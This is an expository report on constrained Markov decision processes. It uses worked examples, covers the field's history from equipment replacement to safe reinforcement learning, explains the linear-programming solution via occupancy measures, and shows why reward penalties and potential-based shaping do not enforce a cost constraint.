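# Constrained Markov decision processes and constrained policy optimisation

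## Markov decision processes and what a cost constraint adds

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models a decision-maker who acts repeatedly under uncertainty and tries to maximise one quantity, but must keep the expected total of one or more others within set limits. Operations researchers studied the first problems of this kind in the 1960s, mostly to decide when to replace worn equipment. Telecommunications engineers later used the model to weigh throughput against delay. Since about 2017 it has been a common way to formulate safe reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and must limit the harm it does.

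### The model without a constraint

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) extends the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. A small example with all the parts is a robot that delivers parcels around a building. The numbers in the example are chosen for easy arithmetic.

The *state* s is everything that affects what can happen next. Here it is only whether the battery is full or low. In each state the robot takes an *action* a, either delivering the next parcel or recharging. *Transition probabilities* P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′. They depend on the current state and action but on nothing earlier, which is what "Markov" refers to. A delivery on a full battery leaves the battery low half the time. Recharging always fills it. A delivery on a low battery drains it completely one time in five, and someone then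 has to finish the delivery and bring the robot back charged; otherwise the battery stays low. Each step gives a *reward* r(s, a), which is 1 for a delivery and 0 for recharging.

The model also has a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that delivers at every step forever collects a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The last part of the model is the *starting distribution* μ, which gives the probability of each first state. For now, the robot always starts full.

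A *policy* π is the rule for choosing actions. In the general definition that Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, sets out, a policy may consult the entire history of states and actions. A *stationary* policy looks at the current state alone and takes action a with probability π(a | s), so it may choose at random. A *deterministic* policy is a stationary one that never does. What a policy earns is its expected discounted total of reward,

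J_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the expectation E averages over the starting state, the policy's own random choices and the transitions. A cautious robot that delivers on a full battery and always recharges on a low one has J_r = 6.90. A bold robot that never recharges has J_r = 10. For an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, as Kallenberg notes, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and here it is the bold one.

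The *value* V_r(s) of a state is the same expected total for a robot that starts in s. The action value Q_r(s, a) is the total if the robot first takes action a in s and follows the policy from then on. Their difference,

A_r(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) − V_r(s),

is the *advantage* of the action: how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. Under the cautious policy a low battery has value 6.21. One delivery from there, followed by a return to cautious habits, is worth 6.71. The advantage of that delivery is therefore 0.50. (These symbols are close to universal; Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a recent textbook, uses the same s, a, r, π, V, Q and γ.)

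All of these figures need the transition probabilities, and the designer of a real robot seldom has them. Reinforcement learning works from experience instead. In *policy gradient* methods, the family behind most of the algorithms for constrained problems, the policy is a function with adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, that turns a state into action probabilities. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes with the current policy, estimates the advantage of every action the robot took, and then shifts θ so that the actions that did better than average become more likely and the others less likely. In symbols, it moves θ a little way along

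∇J_r(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ A_r(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The policy updates have to be small because the advantages describe the current policy and become inaccurate as the policy changes. Through these updates, a robot that usually recharges when its battery is low, but occasionally tries a delivery, would learn that deliveries earn more reward. It would make more and more of them until it hardly recharged at all, because its reward includes no penalty for the trips to fetch it when its battery runs out.

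### A cost and a budget

One could subtract something from the reward for each rescue, and whether that comes to the same thing is a question of its own. The CMDP keeps the two quantities apart. Alongside r it has a *cost* c(s, a), a second number charged at each step. In the example the charge is 1 whenever somebody has to fetch the robot, so a delivery on a low battery costs 0.2 on average and every other action costs nothing. J_c(π) is the expected discounted total of c, defined exactly as J_r is for r. The *budget* d is the most that J_c may reach, and the problem reads:

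maximise J_r(π) over policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

If there are several costs, each has its own inequality of this form and its own budget. A policy that satisfies all of them is *feasible*. Cost also has its own value V_c and advantage A_c. A positive cost advantage is undesirable, because it means the action is expected to incur more cost than the policy's average in that state. Under the cautious policy, delivering on a low battery has a reward advantage of 0.50 and a cost advantage of 0.20.

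If d = 0.5, the bold policy is infeasible. The cautious policy is feasible but uses none of the budget, and a third policy does better by randomising in the low state.

| What the robot does on a low battery | J_r, starting full | J_c, starting full | J_c, starting low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recharges | 6.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivers with probability 0.575 | 8.16 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Always delivers | 10 | 1.23 | 1.51 |

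No deterministic policy matches the middle row, so the guarantee that an ordinary MDP has an optimal deterministic policy does not carry over to constrained MDPs. However, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves, for a broad class of discounted problems with M constraints and at least one feasible policy, that some stationary policy is optimal and uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. The robot has one constraint, and it has to choose randomly between two actions in one state.

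A cost constraint can also make the best policy depend on the starting state, whereas in an ordinary MDP a single policy can be best from every starting state. In the last column of the table, the policy that uses exactly the budget when the robot starts with a full battery exceeds it when the robot starts with a low one. Kallenberg points out that, in general, no policy for a constrained problem is optimal for all starting states simultaneously, which is why the starting distribution has to be part of the problem. If the robot started half its days with a full battery and half with a low one, J_c for the middle policy would be the average of the two figures, about 0.56, and the policy would no longer be feasible.

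The constraint J_c ≤ d limits an average, taken over starting states and over everything random that follows. Individual episodes can exceed d, and in the example many do. A single rescue within the first seven steps has a discounted cost above 0.5, and under the middle policy about 30% of runs contain one. The policy is still feasible because the other runs have lower costs. The constraint also sets no limit at any single step, so each delivery on a low battery carries its full one-in-five risk. Discounting loosens the limit further. A rescue at step 50 adds only about 0.005 to the discounted cost, so a robot left running forever will go flat repeatedly while J_c stays at 0.5.

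A limit that must hold on every run requires a different problem. In *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (2006), Piunovskiy required a second discounted loss to stay below a given value with probability 1. He showed that this problem reduces to a standard MDP, which can be solved with dynamic programming, the usual step-by-step method for such models. Limits on rare and single-episode costs have since become the subject of a separate literature.

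How much the averaging matters depends on what the cost measures. For an electricity bill or the mean delay in a queue, the average may be exactly what the operator cares about. If an accident incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and there is no discounting, J_c is the probability of an accident per episode and the budget is a ceiling on that probability. The earliest constrained problems had this form.

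### From worn machines to safe reinforcement learning

Cyrus Derman, an operations researcher, published a constrained Markov decision problem in 1963 in *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*. An inspector checks a system at regular intervals, classifies its condition into one of finitely many states, and decides whether to maintain or replace it. Waiting longer to replace the system avoids wasting good equipment but increases the risk that it fails in service. Derman looked for the rule that maximises the expected time between replacements while keeping the probability of replacement through certain undesirable states below prescribed limits.

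Peter Kolesar studied nearly the same problem in *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment* (1967), with a bound on the probability of an in-service failure. He found that the optimal policy for equipment that ages is a simple rule he called a randomised control limit rule. The inspector replaces the machine once its wear passes a limit, and chooses at random whether to replace it when its wear is exactly at the limit, much as the delivery robot tosses a coin.

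*Probability Bounds in Replacement Policies for Markov Systems*, which appeared a few years after Kolesar's paper, gives a practical reason to bound failures rather than put a price on them. It assumes that nobody knows the precise costs, only that a failure costs orders of magnitude more than a replacement, which makes a bound on the hazard easier to state than a price. The paper also works out the range of prices at which an ordinary minimum-cost calculation would give the same solution, and concludes that the two approaches appear essentially equivalent. That conclusion applies to its own replacement problem, where the optimal policy happens to involve no randomising, and does not carry over to the robot, whose best policy must randomise.

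Meanwhile, Derman and others were working out which mathematical methods suited the constraints. Derman's *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* (1962) had already derived optimal rules for several problems of this type by linear programming, the standard technique for maximising a linear quantity under linear inequalities. Derman and Morton Klein's *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* (1965) extended the approach to problems that end after a finite time, and noted that linear programming avoids the difficulty dynamic programming has with large numbers of side constraints.

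When the criterion is the long-run average per step, without discounting, a constraint can mean that no stationary policy is optimal. *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (Derman and Strauch, 1966) showed that a policy still needs only the current state and the time. For any rule, however much history it uses, one can calculate the probability that it chooses each action given the current state and the time. A new rule that uses only those probabilities reaches each combination of state and action as often as the original does at every step. According to Kallenberg, the discounted problem always has a stationary optimal policy, which does not need the time either, so this form is considerably easier to work with.

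Derman gathered much of this in his 1970 book on finite-state Markovian decision processes. Kallenberg treats its seventh chapter, on state-action frequencies and problems with constraints, as the starting point for the study of MDPs with additional constraints. He gives inventory management as a natural use, where the aim is to minimise the total cost of stock while keeping the number of shortages below a given limit. The title of Derman and Veinott's 1972 paper, *Constrained Markov decision chains*, is close to the subject's present name.

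The next large group of problems came from communication networks. A network that admits more traffic delivers more data, but its queues and delays grow. Lazar (1983), in *Optimal flow control of a class of queueing networks in equilibrium*, maximised throughput under a bound on the average delay, and found that a "window" mechanism achieves the maximum. A window is simple to build, since it only caps how many packets a sender may have in transit at once. Ma and Makowski, in *Optimality Results for a Simple Flow Control Problem* (1987), explicitly cast a related problem as a constrained MDP. They maximised the throughput of a single queue subject to a bound on its average length, and found that the optimal strategy is a threshold at which the average length equals the bound.

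The need for such methods grew as voice, video and data came to share one network. Telephone calls had all needed the same resources and quality of service. Altman explains in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* that calls on the newer networks typically need different amounts of bandwidth and different bounds on delay, loss and throughput, which makes the decision to admit a call much more complex. Some of these networks offered contracts that guaranteed bounds on performance for the whole session as long as the sender kept to agreed limits on its traffic.

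Eitan Altman also wrote *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the book that gave the theory its standard form, which Routledge lists as published in March 1999. It treats a single controller with several objectives, who minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. (This report maximises a reward instead, which differs only in sign.) According to Routledge's description, the first part covers finite state spaces and reduces the constrained problem to a linear program, and the rest extends the results to infinite state spaces and to approximation.

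Safe reinforcement learning uses these definitions almost unchanged, with progress on a task as the reward and events such as collisions as the costs. Bista's textbook covers it alongside multi-agent and hierarchical learning, and extends the usual notation to costs and constraints. In the classical replacement and queueing problems, the analyst had a model of the system with known transition probabilities. A learning robot, however, has no such model and often faces far too many states to list, so its training algorithm has to estimate both J_r and J_c from sampled episodes. An error in the estimate of J_c can make an infeasible policy look feasible.

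## Altman's constrained problem solved as a linear program

An analyst who knows the transition probabilities and can list all the states can solve a constrained Markov decision process exactly. The method in the first part of Altman's book searches over how often each action occurs in each state, rather than over policies directly. The reward, the cost and the dynamics are all linear in these frequencies, so the problem becomes a linear program that ordinary software can solve.

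### Counting discounted visits

The *occupancy measure* of a policy π is a table with one number for each pair of state and action:

x_π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The occupancy measure gives, for each state s and action a, the expected number of times the agent takes a in s, where a visit at step t counts for γᵗ. Since the agent takes one action at every step, the entries add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Many authors multiply the entries by 1 − γ to turn them into a probability distribution, as Szepesvári (2020) does in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. The factor is easy to misplace. *Linear programming formulation*, a set of online notes updated in March 2026, includes it in the definition of the occupancy measure but leaves it out of the equations that the measure has to satisfy.

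At step t the expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of r(s, a) times the probability that the agent is in s and takes a. Multiplying by γᵗ and adding up the steps gives

J_r(π) = Σ x_π(s, a) r(s, a) and J_c(π) = Σ x_π(s, a) c(s, a),

where both sums run over all pairs of state and action. Once the table is known, the policy itself is no longer needed to work out either total.

A two-state example, adapted from Szepesvári's, is small enough to solve by hand. In state L the agent can stay, for no reward and no cost, or move to state R, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. R pays 1 a step forever at no cost, and the agent never leaves it. The discount factor is 1/2, the agent starts in L with probability 3/4 and otherwise in R, and the budget is 1/4. The occupancy measure has three entries, x(L, stay), x(L, move) and x(R), and the totals are

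J_r = x(L, move) + x(R) and J_c = x(L, move).

Changing the unknowns to the occupancy measure makes the expected cost linear even in this example, because the cost is then a single entry of the table. In terms of the probability p that the agent moves when it is in L, the cost is the nonlinear function 1.5p/(1 + p).

### The flow equations and the program

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because the visits to a state have to come from somewhere. Either the agent starts in the state, or it arrives from wherever it was one step earlier, and that extra step multiplies the visit by γ. For every state s, therefore,

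Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

where the sum on the right runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. These are the *flow equations*. In the example there are two of them:

x(L, stay) + x(L, move) = 3/4 + ½ x(L, stay)

x(R) = 1/4 + ½ x(L, move) + ½ x(R).

The converse also holds: any non-negative table that satisfies the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. Maximising over policies is therefore the same as solving this linear program:

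maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to the flow equation for every state s,

Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d,

and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

Linear programs for ordinary MDPs are older than the constrained theory. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, in *The Linear Programming Approach*, trace them to work by De Ghellinck, d'Epenoux and Manne in the early 1960s. The first papers used the dual program, whose variables are the values of the states. For an ordinary MDP, choosing between either linear program and dynamic programming involves trade-offs. Derman and Klein pointed out an advantage of linear programming for problems with a budget, which is that each further cost adds only one linear constraint.

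To solve the example, write m for x(L, move). The first flow equation gives x(L, stay) = 1.5 − 2m and the second gives x(R) = 0.5 + m. The reward is then J_r = 0.5 + 2m and the cost is J_c = m. Reward rises with m, so the best choice is the largest m that the budget allows, which is 1/4. The occupancies are 1, 1/4 and 3/4, and J_r is 1.0. (A slightly larger budget would add twice as much reward as it adds cost. This exchange rate is the Lagrange multiplier, on which a whole family of learning algorithms depends.)

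To recover a policy, divide each entry by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′), summing over all actions a′ in s.

Out of 1.25 discounted visits to L, the agent moves on 0.25, so the optimal policy moves there with probability 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If a state has no visits in the table, the policy can choose any action there, because the agent never reaches it.

| What the agent does in L | x(L, stay) | x(L, move) | x(R) | J_r | J_c |
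|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Moves with probability 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Always moves | 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 0.75 |

The only deterministic policy within the budget is to always stay, and it earns half as much as the optimum. Adding a fixed penalty to the reward cannot make the middle row the unique optimum either, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

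The same calculation gives the delivery robot's probability of 0.575. Each delivery on a low battery has an expected cost of 0.2, so a budget of 0.5 allows 2.5 discounted deliveries of this kind. The flow equations give 4.345 discounted visits to the low state, so the probability of delivering in that state is 2.5/4.345, or 0.575.

### Why a stationary policy is enough

The linear program yields a stationary policy, but the original problem also allows policies that depend on the whole history. Szepesvári's post gives a short proof that none of those can do better.

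Take any policy π, however much history it uses, and compute its occupancy measure x_π. Apply the division rule to that table to get a stationary policy π′. Now write ν(s) for the discounted visits that π makes to state s, whatever the action. By construction x_π(s, a) = ν(s) π′(a | s), and substituting this into the flow equations gives

ν(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ ν(s′) P′(s | s′),

where P′(s | s′) is the chance of going from s′ to s in one step under π′. The visits that π′ itself makes satisfy exactly the same equations. Because γ is below 1, the equations have only one solution: if there were two, one more step would shrink the difference between them by at least the factor γ and yet leave it unchanged, so the difference has to be zero. The two policies therefore visit every state equally often and have the same occupancy measure, the same J_r and the same J_c.

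Derman and Strauch had shown that a policy can depend on just the current state and the time instead of the full history. For discounted total costs, the policy need not depend on the time either, because the occupancy measure sums over all time steps.

In the example, an agent that starts in L could decide once, at the first step, moving with probability 1/3 and otherwise staying in L forever. This policy is not stationary, because it depends on the time. It makes 1/4 of a discounted move, and all three of its occupancies equal those of the policy that moves with probability 0.2 at every step.

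A constraint on the expected discounted total cost does not distinguish between the two policies, although their individual runs differ. An agent that moves with probability 0.2 at every step eventually leaves L, so three quarters of all runs incur the cost of 1, many of them late, when discounting has made it small. If the agent decides only once, a quarter of runs incur the cost, all at the first step, when it is not yet discounted.

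### How much randomising the optimum needs

The number of constraints in the linear program limits how often the policy has to randomise. The tables that satisfy the constraints form a polyhedron, and if the program has an optimum, at least one corner is optimal. A corner has at most as many positive entries as there are constraints, not counting the requirement that entries be non-negative.

An ordinary MDP has one flow equation per state, which allows at most as many positive entries as there are states. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one positive entry, so each has exactly one and the policy is deterministic. A state that the agent never visits has no positive entry, but its flow equation is then satisfied automatically, so each visited state still has exactly one. K cost constraints allow up to K more positive entries. These may all fall in one state or be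 spread over several, so the optimal policy needs to randomise in at most K states. A budget that the optimum does not exhaust allows no extra positive entry. The example has two flow equations and one exhausted budget, and its solution has three positive entries.

*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends the bound beyond finite problems. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that randomising in more than K states is never necessary if every deterministic policy leads to a single group of states that the process keeps revisiting. The same paper shows that when there is only one constraint, a round-robin policy, which varies its actions over time without randomness, is also optimal.

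The agent can also randomise only once, at the start. Each corner of the solid without budgets belongs to a deterministic policy, and an optimal table for K constraints is a weighted average of at most K + 1 of these corners. The agent can therefore draw one of at most K + 1 deterministic policies, using the weights as probabilities, and follow it throughout. The agent that decides once, for example, follows the always-move policy with probability 1/3 and the always-stay policy with probability 2/3. The weight of 1/3 is higher than the stationary policy's 0.2 because the stationary policy gets a new chance to move at every step.

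Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, prove this mixture result for a class of undiscounted problems in which costs accumulate until the process reaches a final state, which some policies may never reach. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, instead start from a randomised stationary policy and study when its occupancy measure splits into those of simpler policies.

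The choice between the two forms of the optimum matters to an operator. Under the mixture, a third of the runs follow a policy with an expected cost of 0.75, three times the budget, and the average meets the budget only because the remaining runs cost nothing. That may be reasonable for a large fleet of identical machines, but it is harder to defend for a single machine that runs once.

### The starting distribution and Haviv's objection

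As with the delivery robot, the best policy depends on where the agent is likely to start. Suppose it starts in L with probability 1/2 instead of 3/4. The flow equations then give x(L, stay) = 1 − 2m and x(R) = 1 + m. The budget still sets m to 1/4, so the occupancies are 1/2, 1/4 and 5/4. The optimal policy moves with probability 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 and earns 1.5.

The rewards and transitions are the same, but more runs now start in R. Those runs use none of the budget, so each run that starts in L can use more of it. The new policy would be infeasible in the original problem, where its expected cost is 0.375. The old policy would be feasible in the new problem but would earn only 1.33.

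The dependence causes a problem once the agent observes its state. In the original problem, if the agent starts in L, moving with probability 0.2 has an expected cost of 1/3, which exceeds the budget of 1/4. The plan that was optimal before the agent started therefore looks infeasible from L, one of the possible starting states. Solving the problem again for an agent known to start in L reduces the probability of moving to 1/7.

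Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, objected that constrained problems can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the basis of dynamic programming. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any state the plan reaches. His example uses long-run averages and limits the expected share of time in bad states to 12.5%. From the first state, the agent has a 50% chance of entering a region it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state y and chooses between two actions. Action a leads to a region that pays $10 a step, and action b to one that pays $20 a step but where the agent spends 10% of its time in bad states.

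Choosing b gives 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15, which exceeds the limit, so the only feasible plan chooses a. An agent that started in y would choose b, because 0.1 is within the limit and b pays twice as much. The optimal plan gives up $10 a step because of bad states in a region that an agent in y will never enter.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that the principle still holds if the limit changes as the run proceeds. The unlucky half of the runs uses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the allowance of 0.125. The remaining 0.025 is for y, which the agent reaches half the time, so the limit from y is 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05. Under that limit, a is the right choice in y. They also prove in general that an optimal plan remains optimal from every state it can reach, under that state's residual limit.

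Chong and colleagues also doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, who thought the form of the constraint was the problem. A decision in y still depends on events that can no longer happen. They also describe a second example, in which the residual limit becomes unreasonably loose in states the agent is unlikely to reach. Haviv proposes applying the limit to each realised run instead of the expectation, which avoids the inconsistency.

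The disagreement seems to be more about what the budget represents than about mathematics. If the budget covers a fleet, or a long series of repeated runs, the bad states in the other region do use it up, and choosing a in y is correct. If it expresses how much risk is acceptable from wherever the agent currently is, constraining the expected total from the start is wrong, and residual limits do not fix that.

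One could instead require the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every history the agent can reach. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, show that the best policy may then not be stationary. In their example, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to the same third state, where it may take a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from the second. A stationary policy can never take the reward, because it acts the same way in the third state wherever the agent started. A policy that remembers the starting state can take the reward when the agent started in the second state, which happens in half of the runs.

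Finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy for this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in every case in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For policies with memory, however, Gan and Mandal give a polynomial-time algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as desired, with constraint violations as small as desired. At each step the agent only has to store a target for the reward and cost still to come.

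### When the policy may not randomise

Some operators cannot accept a randomised policy. Szepesvári mentions websites and autonomous cars, where it is hard to explain or take responsibility for a decision that came from a random draw. Restricting the search to deterministic policies can lose as much reward as the whole difference between the best policy and the worst. It also makes the problem much harder to solve. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, shows that finding an optimal deterministic policy under constraints is NP-hard, as is checking whether a feasible one exists.

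The proof turns a well-known hard puzzle into a constrained MDP. A *Hamiltonian cycle* in a network of N points joined by one-way links is a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Make each point a state and each outgoing link an action that leads to the point at its other end. Charge 1 every time the agent leaves a chosen point s₀, where it also starts, and charge nothing elsewhere. A deterministic policy always leaves a given point by the same link, so the agent either never returns to s₀ or returns at regular intervals of m steps. In the first case the discounted total is 1. In the second it is

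1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ).

Two constraints force the total charge to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ). One caps it at that number, and the other, with the charge's sign reversed, stops it from being lower. With γ = 1/2 and four points, the target is 16/15, or about 1.067. A loop through only three points gives 8/7, or about 1.143, and never returning gives 1. The constraints hold only if the agent takes exactly N steps to return, and since it cannot repeat a point on the way, it must have visited all of them. A fast test for whether a feasible deterministic policy exists would therefore also be a fast test for Hamiltonian cycles.

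The argument fails for randomised policies, because they can meet the target by averaging over routes that are too short and routes that never return. For them, feasibility is again a question about linear constraints. The problem is hard because randomising is not allowed, though it may still be manageable when there are few states. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs with Multiple Rewards*, find deterministic policies with mixed integer programming, which handles linear programs where some unknowns must be whole numbers. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still listed polynomial-time algorithms for deterministic policies under several expected-cost constraints among the field's open problems, as part of its case for studying approximate solutions.

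The linear program no longer applies if the costs have different discount factors, as when a factory discounts its energy bill and the wear on its machines at different rates. Each discount factor has its own occupancy measure, and the program relies on a single one for all the costs. Szepesvári cites Feinberg's theorem that checking feasibility is NP-hard for problems with m states and 2m − 1 constraints whose discount factors all differ. Randomised stationary policies may also no longer be enough to reach the optimum. Feinberg and Shwartz (1995), in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, prove that whenever a feasible policy exists, there is an optimal one that becomes stationary and deterministic from some step onward, though before that step it may depend on the time and may randomise.

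### A known model and a short list of states

With one discount factor and randomised policies, the remaining obstacles to solving the linear program are practical. The program has one unknown for every state-action pair and one flow equation for every state. A robot with ten sensors, each with ten possible readings, has ten billion states, and a queue of unlimited length has infinitely many. Altman (1994), in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, derives the linear program for countably many states. No finite number of operations can be expected to solve that program exactly, so he also gives two schemes of finite approximations whose optimal values and policies converge to the true ones. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre describe finite approximations for more general state spaces, including continuous ones. They warn that convergence to the optimal value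 does not by itself give a convergent sequence of policies.

The flow equations also contain the transition probabilities, so the solution depends on their accuracy. Suppose that in the two-state example an attempt to move out of L fails half the time, and the agent incurs the cost on every attempt. An analyst who believes that every attempt succeeds solves the program and tells the agent to move with probability 0.2. The agent then stays in L longer and tries more often, so its expected cost is 0.273 instead of 0.25. The policy exceeds its budget by 9%, even though the linear program was solved exactly.

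## Why a penalty in the reward is not the same as a constraint

A designer who has no model to put into the linear program can still subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent incurs a cost, and train with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The penalised problem is an MDP, so every method for MDPs applies to it. However, its solution usually differs from that of the constrained problem, and for most budgets no size of penalty makes the constrained optimum the only optimal policy.

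Practitioners often call such penalties *reward shaping*, but the term also covers a technique that adds to the reward without changing the best policy.

### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

When the reward comes only at the end of a long task, a learning agent has little to go on, so designers add intermediate rewards as hints. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer picks a *potential* Φ, any function that gives each state a number, and adds

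γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every transition from s to s′. If the run never ends and Φ is bounded, the discounted additions come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out in its version of the derivation that the starting state does not depend on the policy. The additions therefore shift J_r by the same constant for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

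The two-state example, with a budget of 1/4 and a discount factor of 1/2, shows why this kind of shaping cannot enforce a constraint. Suppose the designer tries to discourage the move from L to R by setting Φ(L) = 4 and Φ(R) = 0. A move now brings a shaping reward of −4. But each step spent in L brings ½ × 4 − 4 = −2, so an agent that stays forever also loses 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 after discounting. Since three quarters of runs start in L, shaping lowers every policy's average return by 3, and always moving still beats always staying, with a return of −1 compared with −2.5.

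No other potential works better. The penalty for staying in L is zero only if Φ(L) is zero, and the penalty in R is zero only if Φ(R) is zero, but then the penalty for moving is also zero. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in general, a change to the reward shifts the return of every run from a given state by the same amount exactly when the change is potential-based. A useful penalty has to lower the return of some runs more than others, so it cannot be potential-based.

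Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary. Without further assumptions about the MDP, any other added reward can make a suboptimal policy optimal. They traced some well-known shaping bugs to such rewards. A bonus for every step towards a goal, with no matching penalty for steps away, rewards an agent for walking back and forth. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with a potential, single steps around a loop may still earn a positive shaping reward, but no policy can increase its discounted total shaping reward by looping.

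Potential-based shaping affects only how the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with the potential as its initial action-value estimates. The potential is a first guess at how good each state is, and the learner corrects it from experience.

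When an episode ends, nothing cancels the potential of the final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the potential must therefore be zero in terminal states. Even adding the same constant to every reward can change the optimal policy when episodes end. For example, a positive constant gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

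A designer can also apply potential-based shaping to the reward in a constrained problem. This shifts J_r by the same amount for every policy and leaves J_c unchanged, so the constrained optimum stays the same. The designer still has to enforce the budget separately.

### Sweeping the penalty

A penalty replaces the reward r with r − λc, where λ is a fixed weight in units of reward per unit of cost. The agent then maximises J_r − λJ_c, a *scalarisation* that combines the two objectives into one weighted sum.

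In the two-state example, write m for the expected discounted number of moves, which can be anything from 0 to 0.75. The flow equations gave J_r = 0.5 + 2m and J_c = m, so the penalised total is

J_r − λJ_c = 0.5 + (2 − λ)m.

| Price λ | Best policy in L | J_r | J_c | J_r − λJ_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always moves | 2.0 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 1 | Always moves | 2.0 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1.99 | Always moves | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
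| 2 | Every policy ties | 0.5 to 2.0 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2.01 | Always stays | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | Always stays | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a penalty coefficient anywhere from 0 to just below 2, the agent always moves and uses three times the budget. Above 2, it never moves and gets half the reward achievable within the budget. The switch comes at 2 because a move adds a reward of 1 immediately and ½ + ¼ + … = 1 afterwards, and a coefficient of 2 cancels that gain exactly.

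The constrained optimum, which moves with probability 0.2 and earns 1.0, maximises the penalised reward only at λ = 2. At that value, every other policy is equally good, including the one with a cost of 0.75. Maximising the penalised reward therefore does not favour the feasible policies, and a small error in an algorithm's estimates would push it to one extreme or the other.

The same thing happens in any problem whose constrained optimum has to randomise. At every λ the penalised problem still has a deterministic optimum, and that policy either breaks the budget or earns less than the constrained optimum. In his blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári calls the belief that the right weights are enough the "scalarization fallacy". In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a simple constrained problem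 in which no linear combination of the rewards can induce the optimal policy.

Szepesvári explains the tie with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, every strategy has expected winnings of zero, so knowing the opponent's strategy does not tell a player what to do. Only uniform play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. In the constrained problem, the opponent sets the penalty weight. The opponent has reason to raise the weight if the agent exceeds its budget and to lower it if the agent uses less, so only the policy that uses exactly the budget gives the opponent no reason to change it.

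Penalties work when a threshold is close to the highest or lowest possible value. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) point out in *ReLOAD* that one of the rewards then dominates, and the optimum of an ordinary MDP closely matches the constrained one. In the example, a penalty weight of 0 is right for any budget of 0.75 or more, and any weight above 2 is right for a budget of 0.

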